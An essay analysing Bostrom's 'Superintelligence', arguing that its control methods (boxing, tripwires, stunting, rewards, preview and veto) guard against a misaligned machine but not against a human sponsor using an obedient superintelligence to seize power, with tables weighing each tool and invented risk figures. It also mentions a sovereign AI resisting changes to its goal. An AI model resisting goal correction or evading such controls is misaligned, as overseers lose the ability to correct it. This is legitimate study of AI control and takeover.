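Some readers have taken the book to be about the machine itself. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument as linked statements, moves from the machine's powers and goals to an AI takeover, and then to the control problem. It concludes that people need ways to design the system's values. No statement in the map mentions a person misusing an obedient system. Because a map of the central argument has to leave out side issues, this omission shows only that its makers did not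 consider human misuse central.

Even when Bostrom writes about human conflict, he often returns to the control problem. He says on page 249 that most of the expected harm from competition would come from projects taking fewer precautions rather than from the fighting itself. On page 231, his list of dangerous inventions that people might produce includes tools of social control that might make "totalitarianism or tyranny" easier. He lists them because a superintelligence could remove such dangers, so he presents it there as a protection against tyranny.

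The default outcome in chapter 8 is an existential catastrophe caused by the machine. In another endnote, on pages 281 and 282, Bostrom adds that there is further existential risk in futures where "humanity survives in some highly suboptimal state". He does not mention human dictatorship there, but a permanent tyranny would be such a future, as would a world whose rulers wasted most of its potential.

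Bostrom thought that people already knew how to deal with disloyal employees, but that nobody yet knew how to deal with a disloyal superintelligence. An author who wanted others to work on the unsolved problem would naturally give it more pages, so the page counts do not show that he thought a human tyrant would be harmless. But this explanation covers only the first agency problem, because nobody had a standard technique for dealing with a sponsor whose machine could defeat every government.

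### A selfish sponsor with an obedient machine

Suppose one woman owns the company that builds the first superintelligence. Her engineers have solved the control problem, so the machine does exactly what she means and never pursues a goal of its own. It gives her a decisive strategic advantage. Because she wants to rule, she orders it to disarm every government and put the world's resources under her control.

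Bostrom does not work through this case in his chapters on control and values, but each tool he describes there can be tested on it.

| Tool | Purpose in the book | Effect on the selfish sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks, audits and records of changes (p. 128) | To stop disloyal engineers | Helps her, because it would expose an engineer who secretly made the machine refuse her order |
| Boxing (pp. 129–131) | To limit the machine's contact with the world | None, because she decides what leaves the box |
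| Rewards for cooperation (pp. 131–134) | To make serving the project the machine's best option | Helps her, because she hands out the rewards |
| Stunting (pp. 135–136) | To limit the machine's abilities | Would reduce her power, but she has no reason to allow it |
| Tripwires (p. 137) | To detect signs of rebellion and shut the machine down | None, because it is not rebelling |
| Preview and veto (pp. 225–227) | To catch mistakes before they become permanent | None, because she likes what she sees |
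| Coherent extrapolated volition (pp. 211–217) | To let everyone's wishes shape the future | Would prevent her takeover, but she would have to choose it |
| Common good principle (p. 254) | To commit developers to benefiting all of humanity | Condemns her aims, but cannot stop her once she has the advantage |

Most of the control methods in *Superintelligence* either do nothing to stop a person who uses AI to seize power or make her stronger, because they are meant to keep the machine in line with its owner. One of Bostrom's suggestions on page 148 looks more useful. An oracle's makers might build it to refuse to answer whenever it predicted that the answer would have catastrophic consequences by some rough set of criteria. Such an oracle could refuse to help her disarm the world if the criteria counted a takeover as a catastrophe.

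But such a machine would not be perfectly obedient. The owner would have the rule removed if she knew about it, and if the engineers added it without telling her, they would create the first agency problem. The rule would protect everyone else, but from her point of view it would be a failure. It could work only if someone with authority over her, such as a government, insisted on it and checked that it was there before she gained her advantage. It would also give a good deal of power to whoever wrote the criteria.

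Bostrom comes close to the sponsor's situation when he discusses "social integration", the hope that a machine would behave because it had to get along with others. He compares such a machine to a charitable foundation set up by a billionaire. Even if the foundation ignored its founder's wishes, it would still have to obey the law and offer its staff acceptable pay. He objects that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent that has a decisive strategic advantage (p. 131). He is writing about an AI, but the objection also applies to an owner who has that advantage through an obedient machine.

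How long the owner's rule stayed selfish could also depend on whether she built her aims into the machine. If it were a genie, she would have to keep giving orders, so she could change her mind, or somebody could persuade her to. If she made it a sovereign with the goal of serving her present wishes, Bostrom's earlier argument implies that it would resist any change to that goal, perhaps even one she later wanted herself.

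She might instead tell it to do what she would want if she knew more and thought better. This would be coherent extrapolated volition with an extrapolation base of one person. A wiser version of her might want to share, or more knowledge might only make her better at getting what she already wanted. Including everyone in the base avoids relying on one person's hidden goodness.

If control had failed, this owner would have lost along with everyone else, so she has as much reason as a generous sponsor to pay for control research. The same methods would work for both. This makes control research unusually easy to agree on, but for the same reason, agreeing on it doesn't commit anyone to sharing anything.

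### Control comes first

Bostrom only partly separates human seizure of power from misaligned AI. He recognises that a machine can work perfectly and still give a few people illegitimate power, and in chapter 10 this affects which kind of machine he would prefer. But he does not name this danger in these passages or list methods for dealing with it, though he does both for the control problem. He proposes a better goal for the machine and a moral norm for its makers, and both depend on the people in charge accepting them.

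On page 251, Bostrom considers how collaboration before superintelligence might affect collaboration afterwards. He first assumes that humanity solves the control problem, since otherwise "it may scarcely matter" how much people collaborate later. This is reasonable, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would take the decision away from its sponsors, whether generous or selfish.

A sponsor can use a superintelligence to seize power only if the project succeeds in controlling it, so progress on the control problem increases that danger. Suppose that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, that losing control always ends in catastrophe, and that one sponsor in five would use an obedient machine to seize power. These numbers are invented, and they ignore any effect the sponsor's character might have on how careful the project is.

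| Chance that the project controls its machine | Chance of losing control | Chance that the sponsor seizes power | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| 75% | 25% | 15% | 40% |

Better control halves the total danger, so the work is well worth doing. But it also triples the chance of a human seizure of power, whose share of the total danger rises from a sixteenth to three-eighths. Each five-point drop in the risk of losing control adds one point to the risk of a seizure, so work on control would do more harm than good only if a seizure were more than five times as bad as losing control.

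Bostrom asks but does not answer whether a human ruler would be much better than a misaligned AI or could be much worse. On pages 242 and 243 he discusses digital copies of human brains, whose motives would probably be more human than those of an AI that wanted only paperclips. He warns that people "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel", and that it is hard to foresee how someone would act if they became superhumanly intelligent and had a chance to dominate the world. He writes that whether human motives are reassuring depends on one's view of human nature.

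In an endnote on page 301, Bostrom asks how much would be lost if the desires of one random human shaped the future instead of the desires of all humanity. He says only that the answer might depend heavily on the standard used to judge the loss, and on whether the machine followed the person's raw desires or improved ones. But a sponsor who had taken over the world would not be a random human. If Bostrom is right about the people most eager to exclude others, the loss would probably be greater with a sponsor than with a random person.
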